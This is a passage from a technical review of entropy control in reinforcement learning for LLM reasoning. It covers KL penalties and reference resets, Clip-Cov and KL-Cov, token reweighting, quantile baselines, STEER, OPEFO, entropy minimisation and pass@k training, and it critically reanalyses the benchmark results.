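A KL penalty can also hold back a good strategy that is rare in the reference model. In the earlier two-strategy example, the sound strategy starts with a 5% share but succeeds 30 percentage points more often than the flawed one. If the starting model is the reference and β is 0.3, the sound strategy's odds settle at (5/95) · exp(0.3/0.3), a share of 13%. The penalty prevents collapse, but the flawed strategy remains dominant. With β at 0.03, the sound strategy's share would exceed 99%. In a language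 model, much smaller values of β can matter, because most tokens barely affect the reward and so have little pushing them away from the reference.

Cui and colleagues found that when they added a KL penalty towards the starting model, entropy became stable but accuracy fell. Their later method, KL-Cov, penalises movement away from the policy that generated the batch, and only for selected tokens.

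He, Liu and colleagues found that even a weak KL penalty can undo earlier progress. They trained a model with β at 0.001, then continued training it with and without the penalty, using the same entropy target in both runs and keeping the original model as the reference. With the penalty, the model moved rapidly back towards the original, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 barely improved. They removed the penalty from all their final training runs.

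Some evidence does favor KL penalties. In He, Fried and Welleck's theorem-proving runs, a stronger penalty kept pass@k from falling, which fits the idea that the penalty preserves solutions the reference model can already produce.

### Prolonged training and reference resets

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA kept the KL penalty but changed the reference model during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, using eight successive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total. They set β to 0.0001, a tenth of the value in the Skywork experiment, and also used a high sampling temperature and clip-higher with an ε_high of 0.4.

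When validation scores dropped or stopped improving, the team sometimes did a hard reset, replacing the reference with a more recent copy of the model in training and clearing the optimizer's running averages. Right after a reset, the model and its reference are identical, so the penalty is zero. The model keeps the changes made so far, and the penalty limits only further ones.

In the two-strategy example with β at 0.3, a fixed reference holds the sound strategy's share at 13%. If the reference is instead reset to the current model after each phase of training settles, the share rises to 28% after the second phase, 51% after the third and over 95% after the sixth. Resets therefore let the small changes permitted in each phase add up. They can also entrench a mistake, because once the model has narrowed to one strategy, the new reference contains little else.

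The clearest test of resets came after the first run. Scores on a programming test fell sharply when the team extended that run, but validation scores kept rising when they made a hard reset and resumed with the same settings. Later runs also changed the training data, the number of responses per problem, the reward or the maximum response length, so their gains cannot be credited to resets alone.

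*Scaling Up RL* reports final gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from correcting the model's formatting. The starting model often failed even easy tasks because it put its answers in the wrong kind of marker.

The team argues that a KL penalty suits their model because it could already reason coherently, whereas a base model has to move much further from its starting point. This could explain why the penalty hurt in Cui and colleagues' runs, but it does not explain the Skywork result, since that model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

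| Experiment | Starting model | β | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Base model | Several values | Fixed | Stable entropy, lower accuracy |
| He, Liu and colleagues | Reasoning model, 7 billion parameters | 0.001 | Fixed | Little further improvement |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.0001 | Reset from time to time | Continued improvement |

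The weaker penalty and the moving reference are better explanations for the difference between the two reasoning models, but the experiments do not separate their effects. *Scaling Up RL* compared ways to prevent collapse and found that GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.0001) kept entropy higher than GRPO without one. Clip-higher and an adaptive entropy bonus also helped. The team preferred clip-higher and the KL penalty because the adaptive bonus required a carefully chosen target. They also found that lowering ε_low from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy without improving learning, so the extra entropy alone is unlikely to account for the progress.

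The recovery after a reset may come from resetting the optimizer rather than the reference. Clearing the optimizer's averages removes the influence of earlier gradients, which could be enough to rescue an unstable run. A developer could test this by restarting from the same checkpoint three times, resetting only the reference in one run, only the optimizer in another and both in the third. If resetting the optimizer alone restored progress, the moving reference would have contributed little to the recovery.

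## Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and other limits on chosen tokens

An entropy bonus changes the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and a KL penalty towards a reference model acts at every position in a response. Cui and colleagues limit updates on only a tiny share of the sampled tokens, chosen because training on them should lower entropy the most.

### A score for each token

For every token in a batch, Cui and colleagues compute

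score = (ln p − mean of ln p) · (A − mean of A)

where p is the token's probability, A is its advantage, and both means run over the whole batch. The average of all the scores is the covariance between log-probability and advantage across the batch. The table gives four examples, with a mean advantage of zero and a mean log-probability of −0.366, which corresponds to the entropy that Jin and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training.

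| Token's probability | Advantage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1 | +0.26 |
| 0.01 | +1 | −4.24 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.26 |
| 0.01 | −1 | +4.24 |

A positive score predicts that updating on the token will lower entropy. Cui and colleagues measured the scores at the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B and found that a few tokens scored far above the rest.

| Tokens, ranked by score | Mean score |
|---|---|
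| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All | 0.003 |

They conclude that these outliers play a dominant part in collapse. The figures support a slightly different reading, which is that a method acting on very few tokens can change whether entropy rises or falls because the forces that raise and lower it are nearly equal. The top half of tokens averages 0.152 and all tokens average 0.003, so the bottom half must average −0.146, and the positive and negative scores almost cancel. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute only about 8% of the top half's total, but that is twice the net total for the batch, so the mean score would be negative without them.

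### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Clip-Cov removes some high-scoring tokens from the gradient. At each update it does the following:

1. It computes the score of every token.
2. It finds the tokens that score between 1 and 5.
3. It picks some of them at random, up to 0.02% of all the tokens in the batch.
4. It sets the gradient from those tokens to zero and trains on the others as usual.

The experiments used 256 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. If responses averaged 1,000 tokens, a batch would hold about two million tokens, and Clip-Cov would drop about 400. Interpolating in the distribution above suggests that a little over 1% of tokens scored more than 1 at the first step, so Clip-Cov would drop roughly one in sixty eligible tokens. It never drops tokens that score above 5, so it keeps many of the most extreme ones.

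KL-Cov ranks the tokens by score and selects the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model or the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one, with no such upper bound. It then penalises any change in the selected tokens' probability since the model sampled them, with a penalty coefficient, β, of 1. The formula defines the penalty as a KL divergence, but the published pseudocode uses the absolute difference between the token's old and new log-probabilities.

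KL-Cov's penalty has no gradient before the first update on a batch, because the old and new policies are identical. With only one update per batch, KL-Cov would have no effect, while Clip-Cov would still work. After that first update, the penalty's gradient in the pseudocode has a fixed magnitude of 1, while the reward term's gradient has a magnitude of |A| times the importance ratio. A token in the only failed response of eight has an advantage of −2.65, so the penalty outweighs the reward only once the token has lost 62% of its probability, whereas ordinary lower clipping would have stopped the update at a loss of 20%.

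The pseudocode for KL-Cov also omits ratio clipping, whereas the code for Clip-Cov keeps it. Since upper clipping lowers entropy, removing it could account for some of KL-Cov's effect. It is unlikely to account for the whole effect, because in the runs by Jin and colleagues, training without clipping ended with an entropy of 0.067 nats, compared with 0.197 for KL-Cov.

Both methods let a developer adjust entropy. When Cui and colleagues dropped more tokens with Clip-Cov or raised β in KL-Cov, entropy settled at a higher level, and KL-Cov gave the steadier curves. By the time entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov.

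### Benchmark results

Cui and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems, with eight updates per batch, and tested them on seven sets of problems. The published averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores, so the table gives both. *Recipe* (2025), the documentation page for the team's code in the open-source training library verl, repeats these averages without explaining how the team computed them.

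| Method | 7B, published average | 7B, plain mean | 32B, published average | 32B, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 39.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 39.8% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 41.7% | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 41.1% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov beat GRPO and clip-higher by either calculation, but using plain means swaps the ranking of the two new methods on the smaller model. Both methods gain much more on the 32-billion-parameter model. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model learned more in pretraining and therefore benefits more once it can explore.

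The averages hide large differences between tests. The next table shows five of the seven for the larger model.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 69.7% | 84.2% | 43.6% |
| Clip-higher | 35.6% | 22.3% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 42.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 67.2% | 87.0% | 57.2% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 74.5% | 84.6% | 49.0% |

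KL-Cov did best on both AIME tests and on AMC, and Clip-Cov did best on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on AMC with both models, although Cui and colleagues describe improvements on every benchmark. On AIME 2024, KL-Cov gained 15 points and clip-higher gained nearly as many.

The GRPO baseline on AIME 2024 also looks weak. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.8%, barely above the 7-billion-parameter model's 21.2%. *DAPO* reports 30% for ordinary GRPO on the same 32-billion-parameter model. The two training setups differ, but a GRPO score closer to *DAPO*'s would have cut KL-Cov's gain by about half.

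### What the score measures

The score uses averages over the whole batch, so its expected value doesn't always equal the covariance in the theorem for natural policy gradient, although Cui and colleagues state that it does. The covariance over a batch is the average covariance within each context plus the covariance between contexts. The theorem connects the first term to entropy. The second term is positive if the model tends to be more confident in contexts that lead to correct answers.

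The between-context term can be large even when the rewards have no effect on entropy. Suppose half of a batch comes from a clear context with an entropy of 0.1 nats and an average advantage of +0.5, and the other half from a confusing one with an entropy of 1.1 nats and an average advantage of −0.5. Within each context, every token is equally likely to lead to success, so the theorem predicts no change in entropy. The average score is still +0.25, about 80 times the average that Cui and colleagues measured. This may partly explain why Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the covariance estimate and real changes in entropy.

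The arithmetic of the score used in Clip-Cov and KL-Cov points to tokens other than the probable, high-advantage ones that researchers usually say these methods restrain. Cui and colleagues also motivate the methods partly in that way. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a token's log-probability can be above the batch mean by at most the mean's distance from zero, which is roughly the policy entropy. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65. If entropy is 0.366 nats and the mean advantage is zero, a rewarded token can score at most 0.366 × 2.65 = 0.97, just below Clip-Cov's lower bound.

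Very high scores must therefore come mostly from improbable tokens in failed responses. Qwen2.5-7B may have started with more entropy than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but a rewarded token could reach a score of 5.65 only if entropy were about 2.1 nats. The maximum score for a rewarded token shrinks as entropy falls during training, and is only 0.05 at an entropy of 0.02 nats. A token in a failed response has no such limit, because its log-probability can be arbitrarily low. The table shows how improbable such a token must be to reach each score, assuming a mean log-probability of −0.366.

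| Score | One failure in eight (A = −2.65) | Four failures in eight (A = −1) | Seven failures in eight (A = −0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 26% | 5% |
| 3.11 | 21% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 5.65 | 8% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |

These figures follow from the definition of the score, not from a count of the tokens the methods selected. They imply that both methods mainly weaken what Hao and colleagues call suppression, the penalising of rare tokens. Lower clipping also weakens suppression, but only after a token's probability has fallen, whereas Clip-Cov can block the update from the start.

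Both methods protect improbable tokens in failed responses. Many of these tokens are mistakes, but some are valid alternatives that failed by chance. In the earlier two-strategy example, the model uses the sound strategy in 5% of attempts, and one attempt in ten fails. If the other seven responses succeed, the opening token of the failed sound attempt scores about 7. KL-Cov would probably select it and soften the penalty, while Clip-Cov would apply the full penalty because the score is above 5. When a sound attempt succeeds and the others fail, the opening token scores about −7, so neither method reduces its reward.

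### Reweighting tokens with positive advantage

Jin and colleagues attribute entropy collapse to positive advantages, because these mostly reinforce tokens that are already probable. Their explanation is compatible with a method that raises entropy by limiting penalties, since penalising improbable tokens also lowers entropy. Weakening either effect should slow the collapse.

Their remedy, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss from every token with a positive advantage by a weight λ between 0 and 1. They tried three schedules:

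- In the stage-based version, λ is 0 for the first half of training, so the model learns only from failures, and then rises steadily to 1.
- In the epoch-wise version, λ rises from 0 in the first pass through the training problems to 1 in the last.
- In the entropy-guided version, λ starts at 0. It rises by 0.05 after any step where entropy is at or above 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 when entropy is lower.

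They compared these schedules with other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using four updates per batch. One control dropped randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages, in the same proportion as Clip-Cov. Another method, Entropy-Adv, adds an entropy term to the advantage, which gives tokens at uncertain positions a larger advantage.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, avg@64 | Mathematics, pass@64 | Programming, avg@64 |
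|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Random positive tokens dropped | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |
| Reweighting, stage-based | 0.330 | 44.9% | 72.0% | 4.9% |
| Reweighting, epoch-wise | 0.052 | 45.1% | 72.1% | 6.9% |
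| Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |
| Entropy-Adv | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 11.8% |

Reweighting clearly controls entropy, and the entropy-guided version kept it close to the target. Reweighting's effect on accuracy is less clear. The entropy-guided version had the highest average in mathematics, but only by 0.7 points over GRPO. Entropy-Adv did almost as well while losing nearly all its entropy. In programming, every method that preserved entropy did worse than GRPO.

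Four of the methods ended with entropy close to 0.2 nats, yet their average mathematics scores range from 43.1% to 45.7% and their pass@64 from 72.1% to 75.8%. If these differences are real, how a method preserves entropy matters as well as how much it preserves. Each row comes from a single run, so some of the spread is probably due to chance.

Clip-Cov kept far more entropy than the random control, which suggests that its score picks out tokens that matter. But if Clip-Cov mostly drops tokens from failed responses, the sign of the advantage could also explain the difference. The control's own result is surprising if Jin and colleagues kept the usual proportion of 0.02%, because dropping so few tokens at random tripled the final entropy. A better control would drop tokens chosen at random from those with negative advantages. Repeating the run would show how much final entropy varies by chance.

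Entropy-Adv can discourage exploration even though it gives extra weight to uncertain positions. Hao and colleagues explain that updates at these positions tend to change entropy the most, in either direction, so increasing their weight amplifies whatever change is under way. If entropy is already falling, the extra weight makes it fall faster, which they observed with Entropy-Adv and a similar method, GTPO.

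### Quantile baselines

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, set some advantages to zero by changing the baseline that GRPO subtracts from the rewards. They wanted to prevent entropy explosion as well as collapse. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with clip-higher, entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80, and accuracy levelled off after step 100 while entropy stayed high. Responses with negative advantages accounted for most of the rise in entropy. Lowering ε_high from 0.28 to 0.26 helped slightly, but accuracy still levelled off. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.6% with ε_high at 0.26 and 32.3% with it at 0.20.

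Their method replaces the group's mean reward with a quantile, the value below which a chosen share K of the rewards lies. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the baseline is also 0 or 1:

- If the group's success rate is at most 1 − K, the baseline is 0. Correct responses get a positive advantage and wrong ones get zero.
- If the success rate is above 1 − K, the baseline is 1. Wrong responses get a negative advantage and correct ones get zero.

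The table compares the advantages in a group of eight for K = 0.4, where the switch comes at a success rate of 60%.

| Correct out of 8 | GRPO, correct / wrong | Quantile baseline, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +3.02 / 0 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +2.00 / 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0 / −3.02 |

With these settings, at least half the responses in every mixed group get zero advantage. Wu and colleagues report about 80% in training with a tuned K. On hard problems, a rare strategy gets a slightly larger reward for succeeding than under GRPO. On easy problems, it gets no reward for succeeding and a slightly larger penalty for failing, which makes it harder for the strategy to become more common there.

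Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that the method limits entropy in both directions, but it misapplies the covariance theorem for plain policy gradient. They put the new advantages into the theorem's formula and derive that, among baselines from 0 to 1, a baseline of 0 gives the lowest entropy after one step and a baseline of 1 the highest. The formula assumes that the average advantage in a context is zero, which is not true with their baselines. The correct update subtracts this average, which cancels the baseline.

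In the three-token example, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the most likely token earns a reward. The formula predicts an entropy change of −0.218η with a baseline of 0 and −0.047η with a baseline of 1, but the average policy-gradient update changes entropy by −0.099η in both cases.

The baseline can still matter in practice, because training uses a limited number of samples, clips the importance ratios and reuses old responses. The evidence for quantile baselines is therefore experimental. Wu and colleagues found that a quantile baseline stabilized entropy and improved pass@1 across several Qwen3 models, while pass@16 stayed about the same. The gains also appeared when the baseline was combined with Clip-Cov or KL-Cov.

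### Weights based on estimated entropy change

Hao and colleagues replaced the batch score with their own, more accurate estimate of entropy change. Their method, STEER, gives every token a weight of

exp(−α · |Ω| / largest |Ω| in the batch)

where Ω is the estimated entropy change from that token. They chose α so that the lowest possible weight is 0.7. A token with half the largest estimated change then keeps 84% of its gradient, and most tokens keep nearly all of it.

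STEER restrains updates equally strongly whether they raise or lower entropy, on the grounds that large increases can also be harmful. It can therefore slow the update from a rare success, which Clip-Cov and KL-Cov do not restrict. To test STEER's stability, Hao and colleagues loosened the clipping limits until clipping almost never happened. Entropy under STEER fell at first and then held steady, while Clip-Cov could not control it reliably.

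Xu and colleagues use a related estimate in On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), but their weights depend on the direction of the change. In each batch, they add up the estimated increases, U, and the estimated decreases, D, and compute

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

OPEFO multiplies entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and entropy-lowering updates by 1 − λ. If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. The estimated net change in entropy is therefore zero in every batch. OPEFO makes one update per batch and doesn't use importance ratios, so it doesn't use clipping.

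Aiming for zero net change in entropy has a drawback, because a model should become more certain about steps it used to get wrong as it learns, which lowers entropy. OPEFO offsets this fall by giving more weight to updates that raise entropy elsewhere. Xu and colleagues describe the rule as a local way to stabilise training and do not claim that it is optimal.

### Comparisons on one model

Three of the papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on *DAPO*'s problems and compared their own method with GRPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests for Jin and colleagues and six for the others.

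| Experiment | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 45.0% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 45.7% (entropy-guided reweighting) |
| Hao and colleagues | 44.2% | 45.7% | 44.4% | 48.6% (STEER) |
| Xu and colleagues | 45.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 52.4% (OPEFO) |

Neither method has a dependable effect on average accuracy. The gain from Clip-Cov ranges from 0 to 5.2 points, and the effect of KL-Cov ranges from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 5.0. Hao and colleagues also tested Clip-Cov on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where it averaged 41.2%, compared with 42.9% for GRPO. This result counts against larger models reliably gaining more from Clip-Cov, although the model is less than half the size of the one that gained most in the original experiments.

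The high figures from Xu and colleagues probably reflect a weak baseline as well as good methods. Every alternative they tried on this model beat ordinary GRPO by at least two points. Even on-policy GRPO, which has no entropy control, gained 4.6 points.

Each paper's own method comes first in its row, which is common when researchers tune a new method and take the settings for competing methods from earlier work. The leads also shrink against stronger baselines. STEER gained 4.4 points over GRPO, but only about one point when Hao and colleagues added it to RLOO or OPO, two algorithms that compute advantages differently. OPEFO's lead falls from 6.9 points over ordinary GRPO to 2.3 over on-policy GRPO, which is the fairer comparison because OPEFO and on-policy GRPO both make one update per batch.

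On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, Xu and colleagues report averages of 48.9% for Clip-Cov, 49.2% for KL-Cov and 51.9% for OPEFO. Averaging the individual test scores, however, gives about 50.3% for both Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, so OPEFO's lead is closer to 1.7 points than to 3.

A further test by Xu and colleagues raises doubts about how OPEFO works. They replaced the changing value of λ with its average over training, 0.001, which altered each update by a tenth of a percent. The model scored 49.8%. The paper gives two figures for on-policy GRPO, 45.5% and 50.1%, so the fixed value brought a gain of 4.3 points against the first and no gain against the second. No gain is more plausible for such a small change.

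OPEFO's own gain is then harder to explain, because λ stayed positive throughout and so cannot have been large for long. Tiny adjustments could explain it if the increases and decreases in entropy nearly cancel, as Cui and colleagues' token scores suggest. Repeating the runs with the adaptive and fixed values would show whether the adjustments matter or the 2.6-point difference between the two settings is mostly chance.

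## Whether higher entropy brings wider exploration

Clip-higher, entropy bonuses and the covariance-based methods can all keep entropy from collapsing. Developers use them hoping that the model will also find solutions it would otherwise miss. Extra variety can appear in a model's wording, its strategies or the range of problems it solves, and no single measure captures all of these.

| What varies | How to measure it | What the measure misses |
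|---|---|---|
| Wording | Policy entropy, or the share of distinct word sequences | Two phrasings of one method count as variety |
| Strategies | The number of different methods among correct solutions, counted by people or a judge model | The people or the judge may group solutions wrongly |
| Problems solved | pass@k, compared with the untrained model at the same k | A second method for a solved problem adds nothing |

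Pass@k does not measure how many methods a model uses. A model that always succeeds using only algebra has a pass@8 of 100%, and so does a model that always succeeds by alternating between algebra and coordinates, so only counting methods can distinguish them. Pass@k can also rise because training extends one familiar method to more problems. Most experiments on entropy report on the wording of answers and the problems solved, but not on the methods used.

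### Entropy and test scores

Jin and colleagues found that entropy is closely related to variety of wording, but much less closely to test scores. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on mathematics and computed rank correlations between its entropy and its scores on seven tests.

| Test | Correlation with avg@64 | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
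| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

On four of the five mathematics tests, higher entropy is more strongly associated with better pass@64 than with better avg@64. On AIME 2024, the association is stronger with avg@64, and the pattern does not hold outside mathematics. A developer who judged a run by its entropy would draw opposite conclusions about programming and instruction following.

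Entropy and scores both change during a run, so some of these correlations may only reflect the passage of time. Comparing finished models avoids this problem. The paper gives final entropy and scores for 19 trained versions of the model, which differ in their clipping limits, updates per batch or method of entropy control. Across these models, final entropy has a rank correlation of 0.72 with average pass@64 and −0.06 with average avg@64 in mathematics. In programming, its rank correlation with avg@64 is −0.86, so the negative result there is not just a trend over time.

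The correlation with pass@64 comes mostly from the runs that collapsed. The nine versions that ended below 0.1 nats average 70.8%, and the ten that ended above it average 73.6%. Among those ten, the correlation is −0.10, across entropies from 0.12 to 0.88 nats. Avoiding collapse seems to preserve some coverage in this model, while raising entropy further adds nothing measurable. Each version comes from a single run, and the methods differ in more than entropy, so the threshold still needs to be tested. If the entropy levels that Cui and colleagues imposed all lay above the point of collapse, this pattern would help explain why they found no relation between those levels and performance. Park and colleagues' runs without upper clipping, where pass@32 rose and mean@32 hardly moved, also fit the pattern.

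### Entropy of connectives and entropy of content

Even at a single position, entropy combines several kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a model writes "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12". It has chosen to write a connective, chosen which connective, and chosen 12 over some other number. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these choices. They list a "scaffold" of connectives and formatting tokens, treat every other token as content, and split the entropy exactly:

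H = H_b(s) + s · H_S + (1 − s) · H_C

Here s is the total probability of scaffold tokens, and H_b(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token belongs to the scaffold. H_S and H_C are the entropies within the scaffold and within the content. The table applies the formula to two constructed positions, one between two thoughts and one in the middle of a calculation.

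| Position | Scaffold or content? | Which scaffold token? | Which content token? | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.693 | 0.805 | 0.042 | 1.540 |
| Calculation | 0.098 | 0.033 | 1.316 | 1.447 |

Total entropy is higher at the boundary, even though what the model will write next is less settled in the calculation and almost fixed at the boundary. A method that uses total entropy to find the most uncertain positions would therefore wrongly pick the boundary.

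Real models show this mixture too. Papamichalis and Ruane examined the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in small Qwen models trained on either extra mathematics or DeepSeek-R1's output. The two scaffold terms outweighed the content term at 26% to 41% of those positions.

To test whether the mixture can mislead someone monitoring a training run, they built a toy environment in which they knew how much a policy explored. At each fork, two content tokens are equally acceptable, and a policy explores if it keeps using both. They measured exploration by pass@8 under the least favourable change to which token is preferred. They then added a format reward and raised its weight from 0 to 0.35.

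| Runs | Change in final entropy (nats) | Change in the exploration probe |
|---|---|---|
| Without an intervention to preserve exploration | 2.45 | 0.000 |
| With one | 1.89 | 0.035 |

The format reward changed entropy by about two nats but barely changed exploration. Content entropy at the forks correctly separated the exploring policies from the collapsed ones in all 16 runs, while total entropy did not.

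As a counterexample, this toy result is enough to refute the general inference that a change in entropy means a change in exploration. It can't show how often the inference fails in language models, or by how much, because Papamichalis and Ruane designed the environment to separate format from exploration. They present the test only as a check that the mechanism works.

In a language model, the choice of connective can also steer the reasoning. Papamichalis and Ruane found that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the connective carries 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it, more than a choice between two equally likely options carries. If "Wait" leads to a check and "So" leads to an answer, the scaffold entropy at that point is uncertainty about what to do next. A developer who protected only content entropy could therefore let the model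 lose that choice of strategy.

Their training runs on real models are less conclusive than the toy experiment. They used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, comparing no bonus, a bonus on content entropy and a bonus on total entropy.

| Bonus | Final entropy (nats) | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 39.6% ± 5.1 |
| Content entropy | 0.655 | 38.0% ± 4.5 |
| Total entropy | 0.610 | 43.2% ± 8.1 |

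The differences in pass@8 are well within the noise. The test was also weak, because the models in these experiments solved only 3% to 9% of problems per attempt, and most groups of responses gave no reward gradient. Two further runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that succeeded more often. In these runs, about 90% of the small fall in entropy was in content, unlike the change that the format reward caused in the toy setting. Pass@8 still rose in one of the two runs as entropy fell.

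### Entropy from successes and from failures

The source of the entropy may matter more than its amount. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* tests this by splitting GRPO's advantages into two adjustable parts. In a group where a share m of the responses is correct, the advantages are

correct: +((1 − m)/m)^β₁  wrong: −(m/(1 − m))^β₂

The advantages are GRPO's usual ones when both exponents are 0.5. If both are 0, every success gets +1 and every failure gets −1, however hard the problem is. The experiment started from this neutral setting and raised one exponent at a time to 0.5.

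Raising β₁ gives the only correct response in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65 instead of +1. Entropy stayed above that of the neutral run, the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five mathematics tests rose from 53.7% to 55.3%, and fewer groups of training responses were entirely wrong. A uniform entropy bonus also raised entropy but barely changed the share of entirely wrong groups. The extra weight on rare successes therefore helped the model solve problems it had been failing, while the bonus mostly did not.

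Raising β₂ instead lowered entropy, but accuracy still improved, to 54.5%. The paper's explanation is that wrong responses often begin the same way as correct ones, so penalising them also makes the correct ones less likely. A higher β₂ reduces this effect on hard problems. With one success in eight, each failure gets −0.38 instead of −1. Consistent with this explanation, each update made correct responses more probable as β₂ rose from 0 to 0.5, but the benefit disappeared at 0.75.

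The best combination, with β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.4, averaged 59.4%, against 56.5% for GRPO, with about the same entropy. Changing β₂ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the average to 56.6%, so either the method is very sensitive to β₂ or chance accounts for much of the gain. Adding an ordinary entropy bonus to GRPO gave 57.5%, so raising entropy uniformly also has some benefit. The tests measure average accuracy over five or ten attempts, so they don't show whether the model could solve a wider range of test problems.

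### Lowering entropy as a training method

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal et al., 2025) found that deliberately lowering entropy can itself improve reasoning scores. This seems to contradict the case for preserving entropy.

Entropy minimisation reverses the sign of the entropy bonus, so each update shifts more probability to outputs the model was already likely to produce. This can raise accuracy even though the entropy term doesn't use an answer key, because a pretrained model's more probable answers are more often right.

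Two invented problems show what the method gains and loses. On the first, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.5 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. On the second, the right answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.1. If training then removes all the uncertainty, the model always gives its most probable answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first problem | 50% | 100% |
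| Accuracy on the second problem | 30% | 0% |
| Expected avg@8 | 40% | 50% |
| Expected pass@8 | 96.9% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises by ten points while pass@8 falls by almost half. The same model can therefore show both kinds of result, and a paper that reports only avg@k will show an improvement. The change helps someone who asks each question once, but it doesn't help further outcome-rewarded training, because every attempt at the second problem now fails. The method also depends heavily on the starting model. If that model's most likely answer were wrong on most problems, sharpening could lower average accuracy too.

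A model can produce varied solutions while keeping entropy low within each one. *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model for producing candidate solutions that differ from one another, but treats candidates with lower entropy as more likely to be correct. The weight on the diversity reward grows during training, once the model has learned to reason reliably. Chen, Shi and colleagues instead encourage variety at the start, with a schedule that raises entropy first and lowers it later.

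### Training on pass@k

If the aim is to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, a developer can reward that directly. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. The objective values a set of k responses by whether at least one of them is correct. If each response succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which grows with p at a rate of

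k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 8, the rate at which pass@k rises with the model's success rate is 5.6 when the model succeeds 5% of the time, 0.06 at 50% and almost zero at 90%. With ordinary outcome rewards, the rate is always 1. Training on pass@k therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

The same effect appears within a group of responses. One way to assign credit to a response is to average the reward over every set that contains it. For sets of four drawn from a group of eight, this gives the following credits before rescaling.

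| Correct out of 8 | Credit for a correct response | Credit for a wrong response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 to 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Once five of the eight responses are correct, every set of four contains a success, so the method stops updating the model on them. Ordinary training would keep reinforcing the successful responses until all eight were correct. Shen and colleagues class the method with others that penalise redundancy within a group, and here the redundant responses are surplus successes.

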